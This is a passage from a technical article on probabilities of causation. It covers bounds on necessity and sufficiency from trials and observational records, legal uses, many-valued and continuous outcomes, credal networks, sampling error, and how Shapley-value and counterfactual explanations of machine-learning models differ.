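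With confounding, the rule can overstate PN. Suppose half of a population is exposed to something harmless, and 4% of the exposed fall ill compared with 1% of the others because the exposed were already frailer. The relative risk is 4, so the rule gives a PN of at least 0.75, but the true PN is 0.

David Freedman and Philip Stark, who had studied the swine flu cases, pointed out that epidemiological data cannot reflect everything about a particular plaintiff, and suggested considering PN among people who share the plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl reply that, taken to the extreme, this would reduce every PN to 0 or 1, because a complete description of the plaintiff determines the outcome. They take "more probable than not" to mean using the most specific features for which reliable data exist. That seems the only workable reading, though it means a new study can change PN even if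 nothing about the plaintiff has changed.

### Cases that the exposure only brought forward

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins object to the attributable fraction for another reason. Their 1988 paper, *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguishes excess cases, which would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played any part in causing the disease. Every excess case is etiologic, but an exposure that only makes a disease occur earlier can produce many etiologic cases that are not excess cases.

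In their example, 24 soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the radiation, 18 would have. The radiation may have caused mutations in six of them and done nothing to the rest, so that it contributed to a quarter of the cases. Or it may have brought every leukaemia forward by five years, in which case it harmed all 24 soldiers but moved only six cases into the 20-year period. Both explanations give the same counts, so a larger study would not distinguish them.

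The relative risk is 1.33 in both, so a court that required a doubling of risk would dismiss all 24 claims, even if each man had lost five healthy years to the radiation. Greenland and Robins conclude that using the excess fraction to estimate the probability that exposure contributed to the disease is biased against plaintiffs. In *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, Greenland (1999) called equating the two without qualification one of the most common errors made by expert witnesses, an error that had by then become part of precedents and legislation.

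PN has the same limitation if the effect is "leukaemia within 20 years", as in the earlier example of the exposed man and his twin. Changing the effect to "leukaemia by the date on which it occurred" would match the legal concern better, but would require knowing how much earlier the radiation brings on the disease, which takes strong biological assumptions. The etiologic fraction has a different weakness, because it counts losing a day the same as losing forty years. For many purposes Greenland and Robins would rather estimate the years of healthy life lost.

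### Checking the data and the assumptions

Combining a trial with records makes sense only if both describe the same population, and one can partly check this. Takers who died with the drug would also have died in the trial's drug arm, so the death rate there must be at least P(x, y). The same reasoning for the other groups gives

P(x, y) ≤ P(Y_1 = 1) ≤ 1 − P(x, y')

P(x', y) ≤ P(Y_0 = 1) ≤ 1 − P(x', y')

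If either line fails by more than chance would explain, no mix of response types fits the data. The trial may have recruited a different kind of patient, or people may take the drug differently at home than in the trial. The formulas for the bounds can then give impossible probabilities. For example, with 13 deaths in the lawsuit's control group, the lower bound on PN would be 2.

Tian and Pearl argue that a study of one group of people can constrain a study of another because the death rate a population would have without the drug is a fact about that population, whether or not anyone ran a trial on it. Every use of a trial to predict outcomes outside it relies on the same idea.

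Monotonicity implies a stricter ordering:

P(x', y) ≤ P(Y_0 = 1) ≤ P(y) ≤ P(Y_1 = 1) ≤ 1 − P(x, y')

If the drug never saves anyone, people who are free to choose cannot die less often than people kept off it. But 20% of the 100 invented patients die when free to choose, and 24% would die without the drug. If the two sources describe the same population, monotonicity does not hold.

Passing the test does not confirm monotonicity. The lawsuit's figures satisfy every inequality, but they are also consistent with a drug that would have saved all 28 non-takers who died.

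### The objection that nobody can observe both outcomes

The manufacturer's last argument is Dawid's objection that claims about whether a dead patient would have lived are metaphysical. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accepts this objection for the joint distribution of the two outcomes but not for the separate distribution of each, because data can falsify claims about the separate distributions but never claims about the joint one. "Never" is slightly too strong, since monotonicity is a claim about the joint distribution and the data on the invented patients refute it. But data can refute such a claim only through the claim's implications for observable rates.

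The bounds avoid the practical form of the objection because every term in them is a measurable rate, and the interval's width comes entirely from what cannot be measured. A point value derived from monotonicity is still open to the objection, because it relies on an assumption that no data could establish.

Dawid himself accepts the bounds. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) derive the same limits on PN, which they call an "interval of ambiguity". They argue that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting what a treatment will do but unavoidable when asking whether it caused a past outcome. They also warn that assuming the structural causal model is known, or that chance operates independently in the actual and counterfactual worlds, can give misleadingly precise answers. Beckers also starts from Dawid's criticism but uses it to build a different theory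 of counterfactuals.

Dawid and Musio also object that someone has to choose the counterfactual world. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. For a woman who took 80 mg a day for three years, the comparison could be with no drug, with 40 mg, or with two years of treatment, and each comparison has its own PN. American states sued tobacco companies for medical costs that resulted from the companies hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had been honest, people would have lived longer and might have cost the states more. To make sense of the claim, Dawid and Musio suggest imagining a world in which people were healthier but lived no longer, although the length of their lives is also an effect of what the companies did. They call this choice a matter of imagination rather than science. The bounds do not address this problem,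 because they apply only after someone has fixed the cause, the effect and the alternative.

Dawid objects much more strongly to using these quantities for treatment decisions. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call that approach "dangerously misguided". One danger, which Sarvet and Stensrud explain in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), is that when the outcome is death, policies that weigh counterfactual outcomes will generally let more people die. For example, the drug would kill 10 of the 100 invented patients and save 14. A doctor who counts killing a patient as twice as bad as failing to save one would withhold the drug, and four more people would die.

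*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) answers the charge that such preferences are incoherent by proving that they can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. It also argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. But the doctor still has to know how many patients the drug would kill, and for these 100 patients, a perfect trial and perfect records together would only narrow that number to between 0 and 20.

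## Narrowing the bounds and handling larger problems

Knowing more about each of the 100 invented patients might narrow the interval of 0 to 20 deaths, but a larger trial would not.

### Averaging bounds within groups

In *Causes of Effects*, Mueller, Li and Pearl imagine a vaccine trial in a population split equally between two ancestries, here called A and B. PNS is the share of people the vaccine saves.

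| | Survive with vaccine | Survive without it | Bounds on PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry A | 75% | 20% | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Ancestry B | 25% | 60% | 0 to 0.25 |
| Everyone, pooled | 50% | 40% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Everyone, average of the two groups | | | 0.275 to 0.5 |

The pooled lower bound of 0.1 is the difference between the overall survival rates. It is low because the vaccine lowers group B's survival rate by 35 percentage points, which offsets most of the 55-point gain in group A. Separating the groups removes the offset. Whatever the vaccine does to group B, it must save at least 55% of group A, and therefore at least 27.5% of everyone.

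The upper bound doesn't change because, with trial data, it is the smaller of the survival rate with the vaccine and the death rate without it, and the survival rate is smaller in both groups. *Estimating Individualized Causes of Effects by Leveraging Population Data* (Mueller, 2021) gives the general rule that averaging over groups never widens the interval, and narrows one end only if different terms in the formula determine that end in different groups.

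The gambler's bet is an extreme case. Win rates alone put the PNS of betting heads between 0 and 0.5. If someone also records how the coin landed, PNS becomes exactly 0.5 when the bookie pays for correct guesses, and exactly 0 when he pays whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the bet.

A person who knows that their ancestry is A should use the interval from 0.55 to 0.75, which lies entirely outside the averaged one. Mueller and colleagues explain that the averaged interval is for someone whose ancestry is unknown.

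Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, had already derived bounds for both PN and PNS that are averaged across groups. For PN, each group is weighted by its share of the cases with both the cause and the effect. The grouping variable can narrow the bounds even if it affects only the outcome and so isn't a confounder.

They apply the method to 192 women with breast cancer. They treat a high hormone receptor level as the cause and death as the effect, and assume no confounding within each stage of the disease. Grouping by stage lowers the upper bound on PNS from 0.237 to 0.168 and the upper bound on PN from 1 to 0.78. All the improvement comes from stage 3, where only 2 of 14 women with a low receptor level survived. If four had survived, the upper bound on PN would have been 0.85.

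Kuroki and Cai also allow grouping by variables that the cause affects. Mueller and colleagues rightly exclude these. If the drug changes patients' blood pressure, a trial measures how they fare given their blood pressure after the assigned treatment. The formula depends on how they would fare under that treatment given the blood pressure they had under their own choice, which the trial does not measure.

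When the grouping variables account for all confounding, the bounds can be computed from records alone, without an experiment. In another example from Mueller and colleagues, 68% of patients who chose a drug recovered, against 54% of those who did not, but most of those who took it were men, who recover more often with or without the drug. Among men, 88% recovered with the drug and 98% without it. Among women, the rates were 1% and 11%. If sex is used only to adjust the overall rates, PNS lies between 0 and 0.297. Computing the bounds separately for men and women lowers the upper limit to 0.015. (The paper prints 0.01, but its table gives 0.0146.) At most about 7 of the 314 recoveries among patients who took the drug were due to it.

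### Mediators and incomplete diagrams

A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Suppose a drug can affect recovery only by changing whether a patient has acute inflammation. If the drug doesn't change a patient's inflammation, it can't change their recovery either.

In an example from Mueller and colleagues, 10% of patients have inflammation with the drug and 10% without it, and the recovery rate is 50% with or without inflammation. Recovery rates alone allow a PNS of up to 0.5. But the drug can cause inflammation in at most 10% of patients and remove it in at most another 10%. In each of these groups, at most half can be people who recover with the drug and not without it, so PNS is at most 0.1. This argument requires that nothing confounds inflammation and recovery, and it does not change the lower bound.

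The gain is smaller when the cause also affects the outcome directly. Mueller and colleagues generated 100,000 random models for each type of diagram. The average width of the PNS interval fell from 0.26 to 0.17 when the mediator carried the whole effect. When it carried only part of the effect, the interval narrowed in just 12.5% of the models.

Analysts rarely have a complete diagram, or one dataset that contains every covariate. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* extends Balke's linear programme with whatever is known. The unknowns are now the sizes of groups defined by response type, treatment received and covariate values. Each available study adds its own equations, even if, for example, one study recorded age, another recorded income, and none recorded both.

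In simulations with six covariates measured separately, the average width of the bounds was 0.397 without covariates, 0.325 with the best single covariate, and 0.317 with all six combined, so the best single covariate provided most of the benefit. Adding a mediator requires constraints that multiply unknowns together, which makes the problem nonlinear. A solver may then stop at a local optimum, which makes the interval too narrow.

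### Causes and effects with many values

A drug may come in several doses and have several possible outcomes. If the cause and the effect each have n values, there are n^n response types. Each type can occur with any of the n treatments received, which gives n^n × n unknowns. There are 8 unknowns for n = 2, 81 for n = 3 and 15,625 for n = 5.

Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, derived formulas for the bounds that avoid the programme. They checked numerically that the bounds were sharp for three and four values and conjectured that the bounds were always sharp. Shu and Li proved this in October 2026.

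The many-valued PNS is the probability that a case would have outcome y_1 under treatment x_1, y_2 under x_2, and so on up to y_k under x_k. For each j from 1 to k, define

- a_j = P(Y would be y_j under x_j), from a trial
- b_j = P(X = x_j, Y = y_j), from records
- c_j = P(X = x_j), also from records, including for treatments beyond k

The lower bound is the largest of

- 0
- Σ_j a_j − (k − 1)
- b_i + Σ_{j≠i} (a_j + c_j − b_j) − (k − 1), for each i from 1 to k

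and the upper bound is the smallest of

- Σ_{j≤k} b_j + Σ_{j>k} c_j
- a_j, for each j from 1 to k
- Σ_{j∈I} (a_j − b_j) / (|I| − 1), for each set I of two or more of the k treatments

The last term follows from a counting argument. The difference a_j − b_j is the share of cases that would have outcome y_j under x_j but received another treatment. A case with the full pattern received only one treatment, so it counts towards this difference for every treatment in I except possibly one. The sum of the differences therefore counts each such case at least |I| − 1 times. The treatments in I must all be distinct, a condition that is missing from the 2025 formula and that a programmer could easily overlook.

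When the cause and effect each take two values, the bounds reduce to Tian and Pearl's. Let x_1 and y_1 be the presence of the cause and effect, and x_2 and y_2 their absence. Then a_1 = P(Y_1 = 1), a_2 = P(Y_0 = 0), b_1 = P(x, y) and b_2 = P(x', y'). The second lower term becomes P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1), and the third becomes P(y) − P(Y_0 = 1) for i = 1 and P(Y_1 = 1) − P(y) for i = 2. The upper terms become P(x, y) + P(x', y'), P(Y_1 = 1), P(Y_0 = 0), and P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) + P(x, y') + P(x', y).

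The 2025 paper applies the formulas to three treatments for high blood pressure. In an invented trial, 77% of patients do well on the first treatment, 90% do poorly on the second, and 74% have a moderate outcome on the third. From the trial alone, the bounds on the share of patients who would respond in all three of these ways, depending on the treatment, are 41% and 74%. Adding records of patients who chose their own treatment narrows the bounds to 51% and 59%. An earlier method gave a lower bound of 43% from the same data.

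For a many-valued PN, consider cases that received treatment x_p and had outcome y_q, and let g = P(X = x_p, Y = y_q). The probability that such a case would have had outcomes y_1 to y_k under k other treatments lies between

max(0, Σ_j (a_j + c_j − b_j) + g − k) / g and min(g, the smallest a_j − b_j) / g

With one alternative treatment and two outcomes, this is the familiar bound on PN. With two alternatives, it could bound, for example, the probability that a Lipitor plaintiff who developed diabetes on 80 mg would have avoided it both if she had taken 40 mg and if she had not taken the drug.

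Shu and Li's proof shows why such short formulas are enough. They only need to track which of the k target outcomes each case would show, which reduces the number of unknowns for PNS to 2^k × n. For n = 5 and k = 3, that is 40 instead of 15,625. They then treat the lower bound as a problem of sending flow through a network with limited capacity. Only k + 2 of the 2^k possible bottlenecks can determine the answer.

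Grouping can narrow the bounds even more when the variables have many values than when they have two. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) uses an invented study of a diabetes drug to bound the probability that a person would stay healthy with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use and develop diabetes without the drug. After correction for confounding, each of these three outcomes has a probability above one half in the pooled data, and the upper bound on the probability of all three responses in the same person is 0.551. Grouping people by family history lowers this bound to 0.033, because one of the three outcomes is rare in each group. The rare outcome differs between groups, so none of the three is rare in the pooled data.

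### Continuous outcomes

Blood pressure and financial losses are continuous, so *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines PN with two thresholds. PN is the probability that the outcome would have been below c_0 without the cause, given that the cause was present and the outcome was at least c_1. With c_0 = 130 and c_1 = 140, if a patient's blood pressure is 141 and would have been 138 without the exposure, the exposure does not count as a necessary cause.

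Assuming no confounding, the sharp bounds are

max(0, 1 − P(Y ≥ c_0 | x') / P(Y ≥ c_1 | x)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(Y < c_0 | x') / P(Y ≥ c_1 | x))

Suppose half of exposed people have a blood pressure of at least 140, while among unexposed people, 20% reach 140 and 35% reach 130. PN is between 0.3 and 1. If the exposure never lowers anyone's blood pressure (monotonicity), the upper bound falls to 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6. Monotonicity does not give a single value unless the two thresholds are equal, because it fixes the direction of each person's change but not its size.

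Chaoge and colleagues also propose a weaker assumption about the dependence between a person's two potential outcomes. They model this dependence with a copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one, and a parameter for its strength. If people with high blood pressure under exposure also tend to have high blood pressure without it, the upper bound in the example falls from 1 to 0.65, the value under independence. Frailty produces this kind of dependence between death with a drug and death without it. The assumption is often plausible, but no trial can test it, so it is best to report how the interval changes as the parameter varies.

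### Networks with many variables

In larger models, an analyst may know the equations but not the distribution of the background factors. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) shows how data restrict that distribution. In one example, a binary effect depends on an unconfounded binary cause and a hidden factor with five values. Two values always produce the effect, two never do, and one produces it only when the cause is present. The effect occurs in 60% of cases with the cause and 40% without it.

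The probabilities of the two "always" values must then sum to 0.4, those of the two "never" values must also sum to 0.4, and the remaining value must have probability 0.2. The data don't determine how each 0.4 is split between its two values. The hidden factor therefore has a set of possible distributions, called a credal set. A credal network is a network whose probability tables can vary within such sets. Computing a counterfactual in a credal network gives the lowest and highest answers that the allowed tables can produce. Here PNS is 0.2 for every allowed choice of tables, so it is identified.

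But this precise answer depends on monotonicity, which is built into the equations because none of the five values represents a harmed case. If we add a value for harmed cases, the same data allow any PNS from 0.2 to 0.6. An analyst who doesn't know the equations can avoid such hidden assumptions by giving the factor one value for every possible response type, but the number of values grows quickly. A binary effect with three binary parents needs 256.

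The computation also becomes hard, even on polytrees, which are networks where at most one path connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Inference on a polytree is fast when the probabilities are fixed and each variable has few parents, because the algorithm only passes short summaries between neighbouring variables. But Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023) prove in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* that causal inference on polytrees is NP-hard when the background distributions are unknown, so no known algorithm is fast on every such model.

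The difficulty comes from choosing a distribution for every factor at once. The ends of the interval occur at extreme distributions, which are the corners of the credal sets, and the best corner for one factor can depend on the choices made for the others. The set in the five-value example has four corners, so twenty such factors would have about a trillion combinations of corners.

The 2023 paper therefore uses an approximate method based on expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting models with hidden variables:

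1. Choose a random starting distribution for each background factor.
2. For each record in the data, compute how probable each value of the hidden factors is under the current distributions.
3. Average these probabilities over all records to get new distributions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model reproduces the observed frequencies, then compute the counterfactual exactly in the resulting model.
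5. Start again from another random point, and report the lowest and highest answers over all runs.

Each successful run gives a model that fits the data, so its answer lies within the true interval. Suppose half of the cases have the cause in the version of the example that allows harmed cases. A run that starts with all four response types equally likely ends at a PNS of about 0.36. A run that starts with no harmed cases never adds any, so it ends at exactly 0.2. Random starting points rarely lead exactly to either end of the interval.

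The reported range is therefore usually too narrow, which matters when a decision depends on a threshold. If the true interval for PN is 0.45 to 0.90, the runs might return 0.52 to 0.85 and seem to prove a plaintiff's case. If the answers were spread evenly over the true interval, 20 runs would cover about 90% of its width on average, but an even spread is not guaranteed. Zaffalon and colleagues provide credible intervals for the distance between the reported range and the true bounds, and these should accompany any result from the method.

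Several programs can do these calculations. A general solver such as linprog in the Python library SciPy is enough for small linear programmes. The R package causaloptim derives formulas for bounds from a diagram that the user draws. The Java library CREDICI, written by members of Zaffalon's group, handles credal networks. The Python package autobound, by Guilherme Duarte and colleagues, approaches the true interval from outside, so stopping it early gives an interval that is too wide but still valid.

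### Sampling error

All of these bounds treat the rates as known exactly. In *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate how much data is needed to estimate them. The noisiest term in the bounds on PNS combines two trial rates with a rate from records. With m trial participants split equally between the arms and n people in the records, its variance is at most 1/m + 1/(4n). A margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence then requires 1,921 trial participants and 1,921 records. Under an earlier analysis, the trial needed 6,147 participants.

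In the simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 cases from each source. Keeping the error below 0.05 in 95% of samples is a stricter standard, so the larger sample size it requires is safer for planning a study.

Noise can also make bounds look tighter than they are, especially after grouping. Suppose 40% of patients recover in both arms of a trial, so the true lower bound on PNS is 0. If someone splits the trial at random into 20 groups with 50 patients per arm in each, the arms' recovery rates will differ by chance within the groups. The lower bound counts differences against the treatment as 0, so its average over the groups is about 0.04, even though the grouping contains no information. An ordinary bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, also fails when two terms in a bound are equal, as 0 and the difference in recovery rates are here. Cheng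 and colleagues give a simulation method that still works in this case.

Adding covariates can also increase the error. Kuroki and Cai simulated two covariates, either of which was enough to remove confounding, and estimated PN under monotonicity. In one setting with 500 people, the variance of the estimate was 0.0087 when adjusting for the covariate that affected the outcome, 0.0195 when adjusting for the one that affected the cause, and 0.0168 when adjusting for both.

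PN and PS are harder to estimate than PNS because their bounds are ratios, and a small denominator magnifies errors. In the drug lawsuit, the denominator of PN is 1 in 1,000, estimated from only two recorded deaths. If the death rate in the trial's control group were 14.5 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would fall from 1 to 0.5.

A change of 0.5 per 1,000 is tiny compared with the standard error of the death rate, which is about 3.7 per 1,000 in a control group of 1,000 people. Estimating the lower bound on PN to within 0.05 would require a control group of about 21 million people, even if the records were exact. With the trial as Tian and Pearl describe it, a 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from 0 to 1.

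## Setting up the causal question for a model that can only be queried

A lender's program adds an applicant's income and savings, both in units of $10,000, and approves the loan if the total is at least 5. Dana has an income of 4 and savings of 2, so she gets the loan. Anyone with access to the program can find out what it would have decided if her income had been 3 by entering 3 and 2. The total is 5, so the program still approves.

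Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) uses the standard name for this obstacle, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". The lender's program avoids it because the output depends only on the inputs. Once the inputs are known, there are no background factors left to infer, so the three steps for computing a counterfactual reduce to running the program again with the changed input. PN and PS can then be calculated by counting outcomes across reruns, instead of being bounded by intervals.

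In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues treat the learned model itself as the structural causal model, with the features as causes and the prediction as the effect. For simplicity, they assume that any feature can change without affecting the others. This models the program exactly but includes nothing about the applicants, such as whether Dana would also have saved less on a lower income.

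Queries don't reveal a model's inner steps. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. They conclude that her gender caused the rejection and her credit did not, because the bank never looked at her credit. But a bank that checked credit first, and gender only for people with good credit, would make the same decision on every application. Someone who can only submit applications cannot tell the two banks apart, so they cannot reach this conclusion without also knowing the order of the checks.

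### What to explain and what to change

An investigator first has to decide whether to explain the model's output or the real-world outcome it predicts. A lending model may rely on calls from debt collectors because they predict default very well, but deleting a call from the record would not help anyone repay. Conversely, if losing a job leads to default only by lowering income, a model that already has income as an input may ignore job loss, even though preventing job losses would prevent defaults.

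Rerunning the model answers only questions about its output. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) estimate effects on the real-world outcome by training a neural network on synthetic datasets with known causal effects. Given a table of observations, the network estimates how much changing each feature would change the outcome. On new synthetic data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects in linear models, but only 0.74 in models with hidden confounders. When several causal models fit a table equally well, an ideal network of this kind returns an average of the effects they imply, weighted by how common each model was in training. The method therefore still depends on causal assumptions, which are made in choosing the training data.

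The next choice is what to treat as a cause. It can be a raw input (the income field or a pixel), a concept (a watermark on an X-ray), or an upstream fact (a lost job). *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) lets any yes-or-no condition on the inputs or on other recorded information count as a cause. But the model accepts only complete inputs, so someone must decide which pixels replace a removed watermark, or work out what an applicant would have earned and saved had they kept their job. The answer therefore depends on these decisions as well as on the model.

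The third choice is between a direct change and a flow-through change. Suppose that in the world

savings = floor(income / 2) + u

where floor rounds down and u is a background factor such as thrift. Dana's record implies that her u is 0. A direct change alters one input and leaves every other input as it was. Lowering her income to 3 then gives a total of 3 + 2 = 5, and the program approves. A flow-through change also alters the features that depend on income. Her savings become floor(3/2) + 0 = 1, the total is 3 + 1 = 4, and the program refuses.

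Both answers are correct, but for different questions. We use the direct change to ask what would have happened had a clerk mistyped her income, and the flow-through change to ask what would have happened had she earned less for years. With queries alone, we can make only the direct change, because the program does not include the equation for savings. If we change savings instead, both methods give the same answer, since income here does not depend on savings.

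Finally, the investigator must choose the replacement values and the population to average over. A direct change of Dana's income to 3 leaves the approval in place, but a change to 2 removes it. If the replacement is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, a direct change removes the approval with probability 2/3 and a flow-through change removes it with probability 1. For averages over people, take eight equally common applicants, with incomes from 1 to 4 and u equal to 0 or 1:

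| Income | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The program approves the last three.

### Different quantities called necessity and sufficiency

Papers on explaining models use "necessity" and "sufficiency" for several different quantities. The table applies three pairs of definitions to savings of 2. Only the total depends on savings, so the differences between the results come entirely from the definitions.

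| Definition | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl, comparing savings of 2 with savings of 1 | Of approved applicants with savings of 2, the share the program would refuse with savings of 1: **1/2** | Of refused applicants with savings of 1, the share it would approve with savings of 2: **1/3** |
| Mothilal and colleagues | Keep Dana's income and change her savings to 0, 1 or 3; the share of these changes that lead to refusal: **1/3** | Keep savings at 2 and draw income from the population; the share approved: **1/2** |
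| Watson and colleagues, using the population as it is | Of approved applicants, the share with savings of 2: **2/3** | Of applicants with savings of 2, the share approved: **2/3** |

Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the cause would produce the effect in cases that lack both. Many explanation papers instead measure sufficiency by keeping a feature fixed and masking or resampling the rest. The two measures can differ greatly for a feature that the model ignores. If a program approves 90% of applicants and ignores their star signs, keeping someone's star sign and resampling everything else gives a "sufficiency" of 0.9. Pearl's PS is 0, because changing a refused applicant's star sign never produces an approval.

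Machine-learning researchers call the quantities in the last row precision and recall. Because they are calculated on the population as it is, they also reflect correlations between features. Applicants with savings of 2 have above-average incomes, so their approval rate is 2/3 rather than 1/2. Watson and colleagues intend their framework to cover logical, statistical and causal readings, and they reject the view that non-causal uses of "necessity" and "sufficiency" are mistaken. That is reasonable as long as the reader knows which reading applies to a given score.

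Even with fixed definitions, necessity and sufficiency often rank features differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) scored the three features that language models cited as reasons for each answer on both necessity and sufficiency. The average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models when they recommended an adviser, and from 0.38 to 0.87 when they monitored prompts.

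### Shapley values and the dispute over missing features

Shapley values, the most popular explanation scores, give each feature a share of the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's software package SHAP (2017) made them standard in machine learning.

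Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S have their actual values. Starting with no features, add them one at a time in some order. Each feature's contribution is the change in v when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all orders. With d features,

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of features that exclude j. Watson and colleagues point out that when the output is yes or no, v(S) is a sufficiency score of the kind that keeps some features and resamples the rest. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which a feature raises such scores.

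This leaves open how to fill in the missing features, and there are three main answers:

- The marginal version draws them from the whole population, whatever the known features are. This is a direct change.
- The conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known features' values.
- The causal version sets the known features by intervention and lets the others respond as they would in the world. This is a flow-through change.

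For Dana, take the total itself as the output. Hers is 6, and the average is 4, so there are 2 points to divide.

| Version | v(income) | v(savings) | Income's share | Savings' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Conditional | 6.5 | 5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Causal | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 |

In the causal version, setting income to 4 gives average savings of 2.5 and an expected total of 6.5, which is 2.5 above the average total. If savings are set to 2 first, income stays at its average of 2.5, for a total of 4.5, and setting income then adds 1.5. Income's credit is the mean of 2.5 and 1.5, which is 2. Savings get no credit because Dana's are half a point above the population's average but half a point below the average for her income.

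Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend the marginal version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Real income may affect real savings, but changing the number in the income field does not change the number in the savings field. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, and the marginal average follows without knowing how the real features are related.

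They also show that conditional averages can assign importance to a feature the model ignores. In one example, two binary features are always equal, and the model outputs the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the ignored feature a Shapley value of 1/4, because its value reveals the value of the first. The marginal version gives it 0. Lundberg and Lee had proposed the conditional average in theory and used the marginal one as an approximation, so Janzing and colleagues concluded that the software used the right average but that the justification for it was wrong. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, use the marginal average by default.

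In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object that the marginal version gives no credit to root causes, such as a genetic marker, that act through other features. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature on an autumn day and a winter day, both at 13 °C. The marginal version gives both predictions the same explanation, although 13 °C is cold for the autumn day and warm for the winter one. Their causal version credits the season for its effect through temperature. It can also divide each feature's score into direct and indirect parts.

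These two positions are compatible because they address different questions. An auditor checking whether a program uses a feature needs the marginal version, since an unused input cannot affect the output regardless of how the world works. Explaining how an applicant's circumstances led to the decision requires the causal version, along with a justification for the causal diagram.

Conditional averages have the advantage of staying close to real data. Kjersti Aas and colleagues argued that marginal values can mislead when features are strongly correlated. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". It adds that only the second is possible when the investigator has past predictions but cannot query the model.

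*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) complicates this position by proving that, with two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal ones, one calculated as if the first feature affected the second and the other as if the second affected the first. For Dana, income gets 2.5 points when it is added first and 1 point when savings are added first, which average to the 1.75 in the table. But higher savings do not raise her income, so one of the two values assumes an effect that doesn't exist. Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed", which is right if readers interpret the scores as causes, as they usually do. The conditional version is still a legitimate measure of how much a feature's value reveals about the output.

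The causal version has critics too. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that it makes little sense to set a feature to its actual value without the causes that produced it, such as giving Dana's savings to someone with a random income. They instead assign credit to the arrows of the diagram, which separates income's direct effect on the output from its effect on savings. This also requires a diagram, which *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to obtain with the PC algorithm, a method that infers arrows from patterns of independence in the data. For income and savings alone, these patterns cannot determine which way the arrow points.

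### Inputs that no real case would have

Changing inputs directly can create impossible cases, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In the lender's population, if we keep Dana's income at 4 and draw her savings from all applicants, we get savings of 0 or 1 half the time, but no applicant with an income of 4 has savings that low.

A model's behaviour on such inputs can be arbitrary, as *Rule of Thumb* (2026) stresses, because nothing in training constrained it, but it can also be deliberate. Suppose the lender rewrites the program so that it returns a total of 1 instead of 5 for an income of 4 and savings of 1. No real applicant's result changes. But Dana's marginal Shapley value for income falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and her value for savings rises from 0.5 to 1.25, so savings now appear to matter more than income. Conditional averages would not change, because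 they use only combinations that occur.

Rozenfeld regards unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that better data or models could partly fix. Whether they are a problem depends on the question. The program's response to an impossible combination is worth knowing if applicants can enter false figures, but irrelevant if the aim is to explain decisions about real people. *Rule of Thumb* notes that avoiding such inputs means estimating the distribution of the data or building a causal model, both of which are harder than training the classifier was. Users may not appreciate the extra work either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) had analysts rate several versions, and they found the clearest was one that draws every missing feature independently, which makes unrealistic inputs even more common.

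### What attributions cannot reveal

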